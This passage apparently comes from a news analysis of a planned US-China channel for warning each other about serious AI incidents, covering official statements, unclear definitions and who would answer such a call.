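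The channel was still being developed in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would be at each end or explain what would follow a warning.

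Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then said on television that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. By the end of November, neither government was publicly known to have opened the channel, and it was unclear whether the channel would cover weapons.

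American and Chinese officials held earlier talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Even a permanent line is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

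The person who answers may not know what has happened. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that AI companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need, and that no American federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents. Armed forces should have less of this problem with their own weapons, if those weapons report their settings accurately.

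The other government also needs a reason to believe that an attack was an accident. A caller is more convincing if he gives the drone's position and promises that it will turn back within ten minutes, because the other side can check both on radar.
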